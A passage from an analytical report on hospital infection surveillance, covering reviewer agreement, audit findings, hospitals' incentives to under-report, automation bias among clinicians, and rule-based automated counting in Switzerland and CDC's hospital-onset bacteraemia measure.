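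Language models can reduce the work of maintaining the rules. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the code for their guidelines, then tested it on examples and reviewed it by hand before the experiment. CDC's protocol contains worked examples that could serve as tests, including one in which two patients have their catheters removed on the same day but then differ in eligibility. Someone who knows the definition would still have to write tests for situations the examples leave out, such as a symptom that begins an hour after removal.

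Some parts of the definition cannot be reduced to code. CDC accepts tenderness over the bladder or kidneys only "with no other recognized cause". A better model might make the connection in the patient with the fractured vertebra. But suppose a doctor writes "flank pain, probably muscular, will send urine". Even if the model extracts the sentence correctly and the code applies every date correctly, someone still has to decide whether "probably muscular" is a recognised cause. A hospital could write its own rule for such phrases, which would make its determinations consistent across patients. But unless CDC adopted the same rule, another hospital might reach the opposite decision on an identical note.

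## How reliable are human reviewers, alone and when checking a model?

Trained preventionists often classify the same chart differently, and outside auditors usually find that hospitals miss more infections than they wrongly report. People who check a model's answers correct some of its errors, but in experiments clinicians also adopted wrong answers that a machine suggested.

### One chart, several readers

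*Implementing an Internal CLABSI Validation Program* (DiBiase, Teal and colleagues, 2024) tested how consistently the preventionists at UNC Hospitals in North Carolina applied the CLABSI definition. The researchers randomly selected 64 of the 1,658 positive blood cultures from inpatients between July 2022 and June 2023. Two preventionists from a team of eight reviewed each culture, and the researchers compared their answers with the original determination. All three reviews agreed on 42 of the 64 cultures (65.6%).

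Pairs of reviewers agreed more often than that figure suggests, on about 77% of the cultures if every split was two against one. Some splits may also have left the CLABSI count unchanged. For example, one reviewer might class an infection as present on admission and another as secondary to pneumonia, and neither is a CLABSI. About 7 of the 22 disagreements were over whether the infection had spread from another site, which GPT-5.1 also got wrong in the invented cases. Another four or so concerned the 14-day period in which further positive cultures count as part of the same event.

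In one case all three reviewers recorded the infection as present on admission, but a senior preventionist with 15 years' experience found that it was a CLABSI. If a model had classified that case correctly, a test against the hospital's own determinations would have scored its answer as wrong.

Practice seems to matter a good deal. In *Ensuring Accuracy*, Holmes, Moinuddin and Steinfeld (2024) gave 109 preventionists an annual test on written cases, with a pass mark of 85%. Only 36 passed at the first attempt. Of the 59 who held the profession's certificate, 29 passed (49%), compared with 7 of the 50 who did not (14%). Of the 35 who spent at least nine hours a week on surveillance, 22 passed (63%), compared with 14 of the 74 who spent less (19%). The test setters had picked questions that separate strong readers from weak ones, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that two-thirds of preventionists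 get ordinary cases wrong. But the results suggest a risk in having a model do most of the reading and staff handle only the difficult cases, because staff would get less practice.

In 2021, California's health department ran a survey meant for the person in charge of infection reporting at each hospital. In it, 345 hospitals answered three hypothetical questions on surveillance and reporting. *Findings from healthcare-associated infections data validation attestation in California general acute-care hospitals* (Barahmani, Parriott and colleagues, 2022) reports that 171 hospitals (49.6%) got all three right and 12 got none right.

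Discussing cases may help reviewers agree. Ten preventionists at four University of Colorado hospitals began meeting for an hour each week to go through confirmed cases and near misses. In *Team-based infection preventionist review improves interrater reliability in identification of hospital-acquired infections*, Castillo, Totten and Pisney (2023) credit these meetings with better agreement.

### What outside auditors find

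State health departments audit hospitals' infection counts by rereading a sample of charts. CDC's *NHSN Data Validation* describes a yearly audit of at least one type of infection as ideal, but audit frequency varies by state.

*Statewide Validation of Hospital-Reported Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections* (Oh, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) describes an audit in Oregon. Though old, it remains one of the most informative audits because the reviewers did not know what the hospitals had decided, and the hospitals could dispute the reviewers' findings. The reviewers checked 817 episodes of bacteraemia linked to intensive care in 2009, spending about 30 minutes on each record. The reviewers and the hospitals disagreed on 35 episodes. They discussed each of these by telephone and referred four of the 817 records to CDC. The final decision agreed with the reviewers in 22 cases and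 with the hospital in 13.

The auditors also made mistakes. They thought the hospitals had failed to report 27 CLABSIs, but 11 of those did not meet the definition. If Oh and colleagues had treated the auditors' first answers as correct, they would have put the hospitals' sensitivity at 60% instead of 72%. The hospitals had missed 16 CLABSIs. Staff had wrongly attributed seven of these to another site of infection, and nobody could find a clear reason why they had missed another seven.

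CDC staff later pooled state audits. *State health department validations of central line–associated bloodstream infection events* (Bagchi, Watkins and colleagues, 2018) covered at least 23 states, and *Accuracy of catheter-associated urinary tract infections* (Bagchi, Watkins and colleagues, 2019) covered at least 19. The Washington State Department of Health published more recent results in *Washington State Healthcare-Associated Infection External Validation of Acute Care Hospital HAI Data* (2023) and *Washington State Healthcare-Associated Infections Epidemiology Program External Validation of 2024 HAI Data* (2026), as did the Virginia Department of Health in *Statewide Summary Report of NHSN External Data Validation for Acute Care Hospitals* (2024). *External Validation of the Korean National Healthcare-Associated Infections Surveillance System (KONIS)* gives comparable figures from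 South Korea.

| Audit | Year of data | Records reviewed | Sensitivity of hospitals' reports | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, CLABSI in intensive care | 2009 | 817 | 72% | 99% |
| Bagchi and colleagues, CLABSI, pooled | Various, before mid-2018 | Not stated | 82.9% | 98.5% |
| Bagchi and colleagues, CAUTI, pooled | 2010 to 2018 | Not stated | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Washington State Department of Health, CLABSI | 2022 | 883 | 95% | 98% |
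| South Korean audit, SSI | 2022 | 2,508 | 80.4% | 99.96% |
| Virginia Department of Health, CLABSI | 2023 | 320 | 100% | 100% |
| Washington State Department of Health, SSI after colon surgery | 2024 | 690 | 94% of all records correct | |
| Washington State Department of Health, *C. difficile* | 2024 | 191 | 82% of all records correct | |

Most of the errors lower the count. In South Korea, the percentages correspond to 18 missed infections and one false positive. In the American CAUTI audits, hospitals had failed to report 66% of the misclassified infections. The pooled sensitivity and positive predictive value (94.1% for CLABSI and 93.6% for CAUTI) together suggest that hospitals reported about 88% as many CLABSIs, and 94% as many CAUTIs, as they actually had.

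The perfect score in Virginia is limited evidence of accurate reporting. Only 8 of the state's 78 hospitals volunteered, and the health department says this limited its ability to judge accuracy statewide. Of the 320 positive cultures, 305 were not CLABSIs, so reporting no CLABSIs at all would have scored 95%. The hospitals found all 15 CLABSIs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 78%.

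Washington's results for *C. difficile* are surprisingly poor, given that this definition depends on a laboratory result and requires much less reading than the definition for surgical infections. The *C. difficile* records came from small rural hospitals and the surgical records from larger ones, which may explain part of the gap. Still, some human errors have little to do with interpreting notes, and ordinary software could probably prevent many of them.

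Hospitals missed between 5% and 28% of infections in most of these audits but rarely reported a false one. Most of the tested models found at least 90% of known infections but also flagged many patients who had none. This comparison exaggerates the gap in specificity, because auditors often sample from all positive cultures, including many that plainly don't count, whereas the small CLABSI and CAUTI trials used cases that were harder to tell apart. The comparison also depends on the reference standard in the model trials being correct. If hospitals miss one infection in six and a model is tested against their records, some of the model's "false positives" will be real infections, as happened at Barnes-Jewish.

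### Who gains from a low count

Hospitals have a financial reason to leave out doubtful cases, and the people who decide whether a case counts work for the hospital that pays the penalty. Medicare cuts payments by 1% for the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017). A second programme could raise or lower a hospital's payments by up to 2% in fiscal year 2017. *Automating surveillance for healthcare-associated infections* points out that ratings also affect a hospital's reputation.

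Hayden, Huang and colleagues, writing for a federal committee that advises CDC on infection control, warned that rewards for low infection rates could lead hospitals to set up clinician panels to veto cases that meet the definition. CDC then began receiving reports that this was happening. In October 2015, CDC and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued a joint reminder, *Adherence to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC's) Infection Definitions*.

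The reminder describes three practices that the Inspector General later named. In "adjudication", a superior overrules the preventionist or hospital epidemiologist who wanted to report a case. In "overculturing", staff test patients without symptoms on arrival so they can later claim an infection was already present. In "underculturing", managers discourage doctors from ordering tests that might reveal a reportable infection.

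CDC and CMS told hospitals to report every infection that meets the criteria. Clinicians who think a definition is wrong should take it up with CDC, but hospitals must meanwhile apply it as written. Hospitals that knowingly submit false data, or deliberately leave out required data, may be breaking Medicare law, and the Inspector General can fine them or exclude them from federal health programmes. CHA's *Basic Training Webinar* (2021), a set of training slides from a hospital association, tells hospitals not to respond to doubts about a definition by deferring to a doctor's judgement.

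Group review is still allowed. The infection prevention group at Stanford, which includes a medical director, can overturn the decision of a preventionist who has misread the criteria. But it would break the rules if it dropped a case that met the criteria because the doctors felt sure the line had not caused the infection. The same distinction applies when a preventionist overrules a model. A hospital would need to record the reason for each change, because the final count alone doesn't show which changes corrected errors and which overrode the criteria.

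Federal checks have been too weak to deter much underreporting. For payment year 2016, CMS reviewed records from 449 hospitals, and 443 passed. The pass mark was about 75% agreement between the charts and the reported data, so a hospital that missed one infection in six could still pass. The six that failed lost 0.6% of their Medicare payments. CMS also identified 96 hospitals with unusual data patterns but selected none of them for extra checks. It chose 25 others because the previous year's audit had found that they failed to report at least half of their infections. CMS accepted the Inspector General's recommendation to use data analysis better when choosing hospitals to check.

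It is unclear how much under-reporting is deliberate. CDC and CMS said they had no evidence of a widespread problem, and in the California survey 93% of hospitals said that only preventionists or hospital epidemiologists decide what to report. However, these answers were self-reported, and someone else has a say at the other 24 hospitals. The Oregon audit is better evidence that honest error explains a lot of under-reporting. Hospitals there missed more than a quarter of their CLABSIs in 2009, two years before Medicare first tied full payment to reporting them, although Oregon had just made reporting mandatory.

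Audits also can't detect every kind of manipulation. Auditors start from a list of positive cultures, usually supplied by the hospital, so they will not find an infection that nobody tested for. A language model would miss it too. If the model reported without review, the hospital could no longer veto individual cases, but it would still decide which tests to order, which model to buy and how to instruct it.

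### Records that seem to support two answers

Reviewers sometimes disagree because the chart itself is inconsistent. Auditors in Virginia found that some records did not properly document whether a central line was in place. A nurse may record that a line was removed on Monday, while a doctor's copied note still lists the line on Wednesday. If the patient develops a fever on Wednesday, the CLABSI determination depends on which entry the reviewer believes.

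In August 2026, *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues) tested models on such records, although for heart-disease registries rather than infection surveillance. The study took unprocessed records from 25 heart patients and asked up to 232 registry questions about each patient. Two certified abstractors, who are trained to extract registry data from charts, answered every question independently and settled their differences by discussion. They also sorted the questions into six categories by how much interpretation each required. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones, using documents the abstractors had selected for each type of question.

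The models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly. Their accuracy averaged 96.1% on whether the patient had received a drug or experienced a particular event, 76.6% on clinical interpretation and 62.0% on the timing of events. They gave the right arrival time for only 5 of the 25 patients. Triage notes, ambulance handovers and nursing records can each contain a different time, and the registry accepts only one.

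Matheson and colleagues think their data suggest that these questions do have right answers. The two abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before any discussion. The researchers did not record agreement by category, so it could have been lower on the hard questions, which involve interpretation and timing. But 98% agreement leaves only about 84 disagreements, and the hard questions account for roughly 650 answers. Even if every disagreement fell among those, the abstractors would have agreed on about 87% of them, well above the models' 74%. For most of the hard questions, then, the record supported one answer, and a trained person could find it by comparing several documents.

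Careful comparison may not have settled a smaller number of the questions. The timing questions produced only about 100 answers, so the abstractors could have disagreed on most of them without lowering the overall average below 98%. For infections, the four Oregon records sent to CDC are a better example of real ambiguity, because trained people on both sides had studied them and wanted an outside ruling. A stronger model should narrow the gap on questions that careful comparison can settle, but on the others it can only choose an answer or report the conflict.

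These models seldom reported a conflict. Their instructions were to decline when unsure, but they declined only 1% of questions overall and 4.9% of the timing questions. A hospital that had people check only the declined answers would have left nearly all of the errors in place. (Carta Healthcare, which sells registry abstraction, ran the study and employed two of the researchers. A company in that business could gain from showing that people still outperform models.)

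### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias has two forms. A reviewer may accept a machine's wrong answer despite evidence against it, or fail to look for a problem because the machine has not flagged one. Researchers study the first form by giving clinicians advice they know is wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, those with moderate experience 25% and the most experienced 46%. This comparison doesn't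 show how often the radiologists would have erred without a suggestion.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% on their own. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with predictions from an ordinary model and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. This did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model, although it should have exposed the bias.

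A trial of a chatbot produced a similar result. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had recently been trained to use AI and evaluate its output critically, so a short course is unlikely to solve the problem.

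All three experiments concern diagnosis, and a chart review differs from that in ways that could help the reviewer. A surveillance definition is written down, and many of its elements are dates or numbers that a preventionist can look up. If a draft gives a temperature of 38.4 °C on 9 June, the chart either contains that reading or it doesn't. A radiologist has no such record to check a rating against. I would therefore expect

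 automation bias to be weaker for thresholds and dates than for the source of an infection, where a fluent paragraph about pneumonia may persuade a reviewer who would otherwise have checked its definition.

Other differences make the reviewer's job harder. The experiments gave clinicians all the evidence, whereas a preventionist has to search a long record for it. Participants also saw only a handful of cases, many with wrong advice. A preventionist may confirm drafts for months and rarely meet an error, and so have little reason to stay suspicious. None of the participants worked for an organisation that gained from one answer. In surveillance, a hospital benefits when an infection is missed and loses money when one is wrongly reported, so reviewers may examine the model's positives much more critically than its negatives.

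In the VA comparison, the closest test on surveillance itself, staff working with the model made fewer errors than the model alone, so they did not accept all of its output, at least under study conditions.

### When checking helps

Whether review improves the count depends on two rates: how often the reviewer corrects a wrong draft, and how often the reviewer spoils a right one. If the model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong drafts and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, the final error rate is

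$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong drafts and introduce errors into 2% of the right ones. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 drafts wrong, reviewers fix 50 of those errors and add 18, leaving 68. That matches the 6.8% error rate of the assisted staff in the VA study, although other combinations of the two rates would too. If a better model gets only 20 drafts wrong, reviewers fix 10 but add about 20 new errors, leaving about 30. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 4% of cases.

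No published test shows that a current model is below that level on real charts, so this is not yet an argument for removing review. But it does mean we cannot assume that adding a person makes a system more accurate. The disagreements at UNC suggest that preventionists would sometimes overturn a correct answer. The rates would change with the model, because the errors that a stronger model still makes are probably harder to notice.

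Reviewers catch errors most reliably when they judge each case independently. In Oregon, reviewers formed their own view before learning the hospital's, and comparing the two exposed 22 errors by the hospitals and 13 by the reviewers. If the reviewers had first seen the hospital's answer and a plausible reason for it, they might have missed some of the hospitals' 22 errors. Even independent reviewers can make the same mistake if they have the same training, as the three preventionists at UNC did.

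Reviewing records also takes time, which is what hospitals hope to save. The auditors in Oregon needed about 30 minutes per record, and those in Washington spent 212 hours on 881 records, or about 14 minutes each. Some of the 11 minutes per case that the model saved in the VA study was probably time spent searching for documents, and saving that time does no harm. But staff who are expected to confirm a draft in two minutes can check little more than whether it is internally consistent.

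Reviewers need to see the source notes even when they have plenty of time, because they can't tell from a draft alone that facts are missing, as some were in the Stanford CLABSI trial. Links to the passages the model relied on help reviewers catch misquotations and wrong dates faster. They are less useful for omissions, because a draft can't link to a note that the model never received.

Rare errors are the hardest to guard against. A preventionist who checked the Barnes-Jewish system's negatives would see about 28 correct answers for every mistake, and after several hours might confirm the mistake too. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice are weak evidence here because their participants met errors far more often. A hospital could measure the problem directly by slipping charts with known wrong drafts into the ordinary workload and counting how many its reviewers catch.

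## Where is infection surveillance already automated without case review?

A few hospitals in Europe already count infections without anyone reviewing individual cases, using fixed rules and structured data instead of a language model. The best-tested example covers intensive care units in six Swiss hospital networks. In the US, the CDC is piloting a national measure that works similarly. Both depend on definitions written for software to apply.

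The usual terms come from PRAISE (Providing a Roadmap for Automated Infection Surveillance in Europe), a network of infection specialists, epidemiologists and software developers. *Current state and potential of hospitals for automated healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (Rüther, Guedes and colleagues, 2026) defines them. Surveillance is semi-automated if software classifies patients and a person then confirms the cases. It is fully automated, and therefore autonomous, if nobody confirms them. Some hospitals automate only the denominator, such as the number of days patients spend with a line, and look for infections by hand.

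Full automation is rare. Rüther and colleagues analysed answers from 992 hospitals in 24 European countries, collected in 2022 and 2023. For CLABSI, 448 hospitals did surveillance entirely by hand, 155 were semi-automated and 24 (2.4%) reported full automation. The true number of fully automated hospitals may be lower than 24, because two of them also answered that they did not store central-line data digitally, and another four gave no clear answer about this. The hospitals were a convenience sample and nobody checked their answers.

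### The Swiss system

Catho, Toko and colleagues (2026) describe the Swiss system in *First results of a national deployment*. Each hospital network extracted the same list of data in the same format: admission and discharge dates, the dates and sites of central lines, and the results of blood and other cultures. It sent these to a coordinating centre in Geneva, where one program classified every positive blood culture from adults in intensive care. The program applied six rules in order:

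1. Group the positive blood cultures by patient, hospital stay and microorganism.
2. Separate contamination from infection. Common skin bacteria count as a true pathogen only if they grew in at least two blood cultures within 48 hours.
3. Combine cultures of the same pathogen within 14 days into one episode.
4. Check for a central line. An infection can be attributed to the line from the day of insertion until 48 hours after removal.
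5. Look for the same microorganism in the patient's urine, airways, bones and joints, abdomen or central nervous system, in samples taken within 72 hours of the first positive blood culture. A match rules out a CLABSI, except that the program skips this check for skin bacteria.
6. Check whether the laboratory grew enough of the same microorganism from the tip of the line. If so, the episode is a "catheter-related" infection, which requires more direct evidence than a CLABSI.

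The researchers counted only episodes that began at least 48 hours after admission to intensive care. Their main results combine the two kinds of line infection, but 339 of the 351 episodes were CLABSIs.

None of the rules depends on fever, scans or a doctor's opinion, so the program never needs a clinical note. Catho and colleagues started from the European definition and changed it until every step needed only structured data. They counted time windows in hours, which avoids the same-day ambiguity that caused problems for the code at Barnes-Jewish. They treated each organism in a mixed culture as a separate episode. If a line's insertion or removal date was missing, the program used the date the patient entered or left intensive care, so it might attribute an infection to a line that had already been removed.

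Suppose the leukaemia patient from the first section had been in intensive care with a short-term line. His two blood cultures grew the same skin bacteria, so rule 2 counts them as a true pathogen, and rule 5 does not apply. The Swiss program would report a CLABSI, and the result would be the same under the US rules. But if the laboratory had also grown coagulase-negative staphylococci from his drain site, the infection would have counted as coming from the drain under the US rules, while the Swiss program would still have reported a CLABSI.

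An answer marked wrong under one set of rules can also be right under another. For the patient with *Klebsiella* in the blood and scans that suggested an abdominal source, GPT-5.1 answered CLABSI under every prompt, which was marked wrong. Under the Swiss rules, that answer would be right unless an abdominal sample had also grown *Klebsiella*.

### How well it was tested

To validate the program, infectious disease specialists or study nurses at each hospital classified 581 positive blood cultures by hand, without knowing the program's results. For line infections, the program had a sensitivity of 86.5% (95% confidence interval 79.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 95.3% (92.7% to 97.0%).

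The sensitivity is probably too high, because of how the researchers built the sample. They drew 407 cultures at random and another 174 from those the program had already called line infections. The 174 could add to the infections it found but not to those it missed, so every miss came from the random 407. The published percentages imply about 20 misses. If, say, 60 of the random cultures came from line infections, the program's sensitivity in ordinary use would be about 67%. The extra 174 also brought in extra false positives, so the specificity is probably too low. Both corrections suggest that the system reports fewer infections than occur under its own definition. (An exact correction isn't possible. The percentages imply that the program called about 155 of the 581 cultures line infections, which is fewer than the 174 that the researchers picked for that reason.)

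The reviewers also used the adapted definition, not the standard European one. Their disagreements with the program therefore reflect faulty data or human error, such as a mislabelled specimen, and do not show how many cases the two definitions would classify differently. Catho and colleagues acknowledge this. They aimed to measure every hospital the same way, not to reproduce manual review.

By that standard, the results are useful but hard to interpret. The rate of line infections ranged from 1.43 to 6.27 per 1,000 days of line use across the six networks. This gap could reflect sicker patients, worse care or poorer data, but not differences in reviewers' judgement, because one program made all the determinations. The surveillance was also retrospective, using records from 2022 and 2023. The plan is to invite all Swiss hospitals to join.

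Setting up the system took a median of 104 hours of IT work per hospital, enough time to review about 250 charts manually at 25 minutes each. Each of the six networks had roughly 160 intensive care patients a year with a positive blood culture, so the system would save more time than its setup took in under two years, not counting maintenance.

### A measure built for automation

The Swiss researchers adapted an existing definition, whereas the designers of hospital-onset bacteraemia and fungaemia (HOB) removed the need to determine where the infection came from. HOB counts bacteria or fungi that grow in blood taken after the first days in hospital, whether or not the patient has a line. A program needs little more than an admission date and blood culture results to identify cases.

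The two main versions are CDC's, in its *Bacteremia & Fungemia Surveillance Module Protocol* (2026), and PRAISE's, in *Hospital-onset bacteraemia and fungaemia as a novel automated surveillance indicator* by Aghdassi, van der Werff and colleagues (2025).

| | CDC | PRAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest blood sample that counts | Fourth calendar day in hospital | Third calendar day |
| Common skin bacteria | Never count | Count if the same one grows in two cultures within two days |
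| Events per hospital stay | One at most | Several possible |
| The leukaemia patient, with skin bacteria in two cultures | Not counted | Counted |
| The same patient with *Candida* instead | Counted | Counted |

The last row reverses the CLABSI result. With *Candida*, the US rules would class his infection as mucosal barrier injury and leave it out of the CLABSI ratio, but HOB has no such exclusion.

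Aghdassi and colleagues applied the PRAISE version to past records from university hospitals in Utrecht, Berlin, Stockholm and Geneva, and found rates of 1.0 to 2.2 episodes per 1,000 patient days. Each hospital wrote its own program, and the programs were in several languages. When the teams ran all the programs on the same data, every program found the same number of episodes. At UNC, by comparison, three trained reviewers agreed on only about two-thirds of blood cultures.

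However, in all four hospitals the HOB rate rose and fell with the number of blood cultures that staff took. Some of this is expected, since doctors order more cultures when more patients are ill. But a hospital that takes more cultures will also detect more cases, and the HOB count alone can't distinguish more illness from more testing.

### What happened when the Netherlands reused its laboratory data

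The Dutch public health institute already collects culture results from most of the country's hospitals to monitor antibiotic resistance. In *National automated surveillance of hospital onset bacteraemia and fungaemia*, Brekelmans, van der Kooi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same data could produce HOB counts with almost no extra work for hospitals.

The main obstacle was missing admission dates. The resistance programme does not require them, and only 64% of the 428,360 culture results had one. Of the 54 hospitals that supplied data throughout 2018 to 2023, only 14 supplied enough admission dates to be usable for the whole period. Those 14 included six of the eight academic hospitals but only four of the 20 general ones, so they did not represent the country well.

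In four hospitals, the researchers could compare the new counts with earlier ones taken directly from health records.

| Hospital | Recognised pathogens: laboratory data / health records | Skin bacteria: laboratory data / health records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 / 350 | 10 / 95 |
| 2 | 370 / 378 | 27 / 174 |
| 3 | 1,078 / 1,071 | 261 / 319 |
| 4 | 1,245 / 1,266 | 446 / 462 |

Counts for recognised pathogens differed by no more than about 2% at any hospital. For skin bacteria, the national data missed nearly 90% of the cases in Hospital 1. The laboratories serving Hospitals 1 and 2 tested skin bacteria for antibiotic resistance only in selected cases, and the national system received only the bacteria they had tested. The program therefore often received one positive culture when there had been two, and classified it as contamination, which was correct for the data it had.

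Nothing in the program's output would have revealed this. Brekelmans and colleagues found the cause by asking the laboratories. A language model or a person with the same data would have made the same error.

The close match for pathogens is weaker evidence than it looks, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from matching individual patients, so missed and false cases could have cancelled each other out. Hospital 1 recorded admission dates for only 42% of its results, yet its total was almost right, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

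They also interviewed 12 infection specialists, doctors and epidemiologists. Most saw HOB as a signal that should prompt investigation, and found it more useful for tracking trends in their own hospital and comparing similar hospitals than for national monitoring. They wanted to be able to trace a count back to the patients it included. They also considered the source of each infection highly relevant, but HOB leaves this out to avoid chart review.

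### The American version

CDC plans to make the determinations itself. Under its protocol, a hospital gives CDC's software access to selected data in the hospital's record system, and the software queries that data on the 20th of each month. CDC's application then determines which patients had an HOB event and returns the results to the hospital. Hospital staff have no form to fill in and cannot enter cases by hand.

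The connection uses Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that gives record systems from different companies a common format for data such as laboratory results and drug orders. CDC calls a measure calculated from such data a digital quality measure. In its training slides, *NHSN Bacteremia and Fungemia Module* (2026), CDC says HOB is its first infection module to combine FHIR with central calculation and describes the goal as "hands-free" reporting.

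With HOB, CDC decides whether a case counts, using facts the hospital supplies. Much of today's reporting is already electronic, but the hospital still makes that decision before it sends the report. In 2025, hospitals sent 71% of their bloodstream infection reports and 76% of their surgical infection reports to CDC as files instead of typing them into a web form.

The remaining work is mostly technical. Hospitals must translate their local names for tests, organisms and wards into standard codes. CDC warns that miscoded or missing data can make the results inaccurate. For instance, if a laboratory gave an organism a code that is not on CDC's list, an event could go uncounted without anyone deciding to exclude it.

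CDC currently limits the measure to selected pilot hospitals, according to its *Bacteremia and Fungemia Surveillance Module* page, and voluntary reporting is due to open in 2027. In March, CDC described the definitions as provisional. A similar measure for *C. difficile*, which would count only infections that doctors treated with antibiotics, is further behind. CDC's *NHSN digital Quality Measure (dQM) Resource Center* lists its specifications as "coming soon".

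### Should hospitals be paid by it?

Medicare's penalty programme for hospital-acquired conditions does not use HOB. In June, the Quality Reporting Center (2026) listed the programme's infections as CLABSI, CAUTI, two kinds of surgical infection, *C. difficile* and bloodstream infections with MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure* (Schrank and Madaline, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against adding HOB.

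The case for HOB rests partly on the fact that counting CLABSIs is laborious and involves a conflict of interest. CLABSIs have also become too rare to be of much use for comparing hospitals. They now make up only an estimated 20% to 30% of bloodstream infections acquired in hospital, and the rest get less attention. For example, ordinary drips in the arm seem to cause about half of all catheter-related *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infections, but no current programme counts the infections they cause as a group.

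The main objection is that many HOB events could not have been prevented. Both sides rely on the same study, in which reviewers rated almost 1,800 events at 13 hospitals. They judged 36% of the events preventable, but only 19% "very likely" preventable. About a third of the events came from the gut, often through a lining damaged by chemotherapy or illness. Existing surveillance missed 39% of the preventable events, or about 14% of all events. A hospital would therefore be held responsible for roughly seven infections for each one that was both preventable and previously unmonitored. That seems acceptable if the measure is used as a local warning system, but not if it is used to fine hospitals.

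CDC's *Hospital Onset Bacteremia* page now defines the measure as an annual standardized infection ratio, with a prediction that adjusts for the number of beds, patients' ages, length of stay, the share of patients in intensive care and how often staff test. This partly answers another objection from Schrank and Madaline, that the measure had no risk adjustment and hospitals with sicker or poorer patients would therefore do worse. The prediction still doesn't adjust directly for weakened immunity or poverty.

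Automation would not end gaming, either. Managers could no longer veto a case, but staff could still lower the count by taking fewer blood cultures, or by giving antibiotics before the culture so that nothing grows. Unlike vetoing a case, avoiding a culture can harm the patient, who may get the wrong drug or get the right one late. CDC's adjustment for testing should weaken the incentive, because a hospital that tests less should also have a lower predicted count. But a hospital could still avoid cultures only in the patients most likely to test positive.

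Another worry is that hospitals would focus less on central lines. Those who raise it cite a 45% rise in the national CLABSI ratio in early 2021, after CDC had suspended reporting requirements early in the pandemic. But intensive care units were overwhelmed at the time, so the pause in reporting may have had little to do with the rise.

Schrank and Madaline jointly recommend that hospitals report how many blood cultures they take alongside HOB, that CDC adjust for patients' risks and exclude events that are rarely preventable, and that Medicare not attach payment until both numbers have benchmarks. They would keep CLABSI reporting in the meantime.

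### Which data are missing

HOB suits automation partly because hospitals tend to have the necessary data. The survey by Rüther and colleagues asked which items hospitals stored digitally. *First steps in establishing surveillance of bloodstream infections*, by Sentís, Dalby and colleagues (2026), similarly asked 17 European countries which data were available for national surveillance.

| Data | Hospitals storing it digitally throughout, of 992 | Countries with structured data, of 17 |
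|---|---|---|
| Admission and discharge dates | 76% | 16 |
| Blood culture or other microbiology results | 70% | 14 |
| Surgical procedures | 58% | Not asked |
| Urinary catheters | 39% | 5 (all catheters) |
| Central lines | 37% | 5 (all catheters) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 31% | Not asked |
| Source of the infection | Not asked | 2 |
| Signs and symptoms | Not asked | 1 |

The data in the first two rows are enough for HOB surveillance. The Swiss CLABSI rules also need central line dates, which fewer than four in ten hospitals stored digitally throughout. CAUTI surveillance needs catheter dates and symptoms. Small hospitals automated slightly less than large ones but stored about as much data digitally, so some could probably start with HOB now. Adoption of standards is less advanced, as only five of the 17 countries were using or considering FHIR.

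A language model could fill only some of these gaps. It would help most with symptoms, which were available only as free text in nine of the 17 countries. Data on catheter procedures were in free text in five countries and unavailable in seven. The source of the infection was unavailable in 14 countries. A model might infer the source from other notes if it had access to them, but national systems often receive no notes. In five countries, legal or technical obstacles prevented officials from even linking a patient's laboratory and hospital data.

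### Changing the definition or reading the notes

A health system that wants counts without case review can therefore simplify the definition until rules can apply it, or keep the definition and have a model read the notes, alone or combined with code. A simplified definition gives every hospital the same determination from the same data, costs little per case and avoids persuasive but wrong reasoning. But it counts something slightly different, which breaks the comparison with earlier years, and it includes more infections that nobody could have prevented. A model can keep the clinical detail that makes a CLABSI or CAUTI count useful to a ward, but someone has to validate its reading of each hospital's notes, and do so again when the model or the notes change.

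Where the simpler definition exists, it seems the better choice for official comparisons between hospitals. People can inspect the data that cause its errors, and a current language model would add nothing to a rule that needs only two dates and a culture result. Most surgical infections have no such rule, because the evidence is often a sentence about a wound.

The two approaches can also be combined, with software producing the official HOB count and a model then reading the counted patients' notes to suggest where each infection came from. One of the four European university hospitals had about 250 HOB episodes a year. At the review speeds measured in the VA study of 52 bloodstream infections, reviewing that many would take about 48 hours with a model's help and 104 without. Reviewers in that study often disagreed with the model about the source, but a wrong suggestion would waste a preventionist's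 time without changing the hospital's published rate.

That separation would be hard to keep if payment depended on HOB. Hospitals would press CDC to exclude the infections they could not have prevented, as Schrank and Madaline recommend. Some exclusions, such as one for a very low white-cell count, are easy to automate because they use laboratory values. Others depend on the source of the infection and would bring back the chart review that HOB was meant to avoid.

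## What do reporting rules, laws and professional bodies require?

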